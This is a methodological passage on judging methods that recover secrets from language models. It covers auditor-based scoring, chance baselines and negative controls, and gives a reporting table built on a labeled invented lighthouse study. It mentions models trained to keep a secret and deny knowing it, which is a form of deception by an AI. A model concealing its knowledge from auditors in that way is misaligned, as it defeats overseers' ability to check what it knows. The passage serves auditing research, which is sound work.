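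An elicitation method is scored by how well a second, smaller model, called an auditor, can guess the secret from the method's output. The auditor knows what kind of secret to look for. It gets one guess at the word or the gender, and five at the encoded instruction. A method is useful if it helps the auditor guess correctly more often, and many of the methods tested did better than simple baselines.

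Guessing can inflate this score too. An auditor that chose a gender at random would be right half the time, but a random guess at the secret word would almost never succeed. The auditor can also sometimes work out the word from the model's ordinary hints, so it may guess correctly even if the elicitation method contributed nothing. For the encoded instruction, the researchers chose an auditor that could not decode the instruction and read the secret directly.

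The original model, which never learned the secret, would also be a good negative control. If a method seems to recover "gold" from it, the method or the auditor must be supplying the word.

A method that works on these models may still fail on ordinary forgotten facts. These models use their secrets constantly and have learned to deny them, whereas a model that fails to name a lighthouse's engineer is usually having trouble with recall. A closer test would be to train one model on text that mentions invented facts a few times, train a second on the same text without those facts, and run the same search on both. The difference between their scores would measure how much the search recovers from the weights.

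### Reporting an elicited answer

A claim that a method elicited knowledge is hard to judge without the details in this table. The examples describe an invented study of the lighthouse question.

| Detail | What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | How many paths the model wrote, and how many were correct | 33 correct out of 128 |
| Budget | The total computation, including any scoring models | 60,000 tokens, no scoring model |
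| Use of reference answers | Whether they affected training, the search, when it stopped or only the final score | Final score only |
| Grader | The matching rule or judge model, and how often it agrees with people | A judge model that agreed with people on 190 of 200 answers |
| Chance level | What a guesser would score with the same number of tries | The most common engineer is correct for 4% of lighthouses |
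| Negative controls | How often the method gives an answer when there is none | An engineer for 3 of 50 ports without a lighthouse |

In this example, about 26% of the samples are correct, well above the 4% expected from a guesser with one try, and the model rarely invents an engineer. This is good evidence that it has stored something about the lighthouse. Knowing only that at least one of 128 samples was correct would be weaker evidence, because a guesser with 128 tries might have done just as well.
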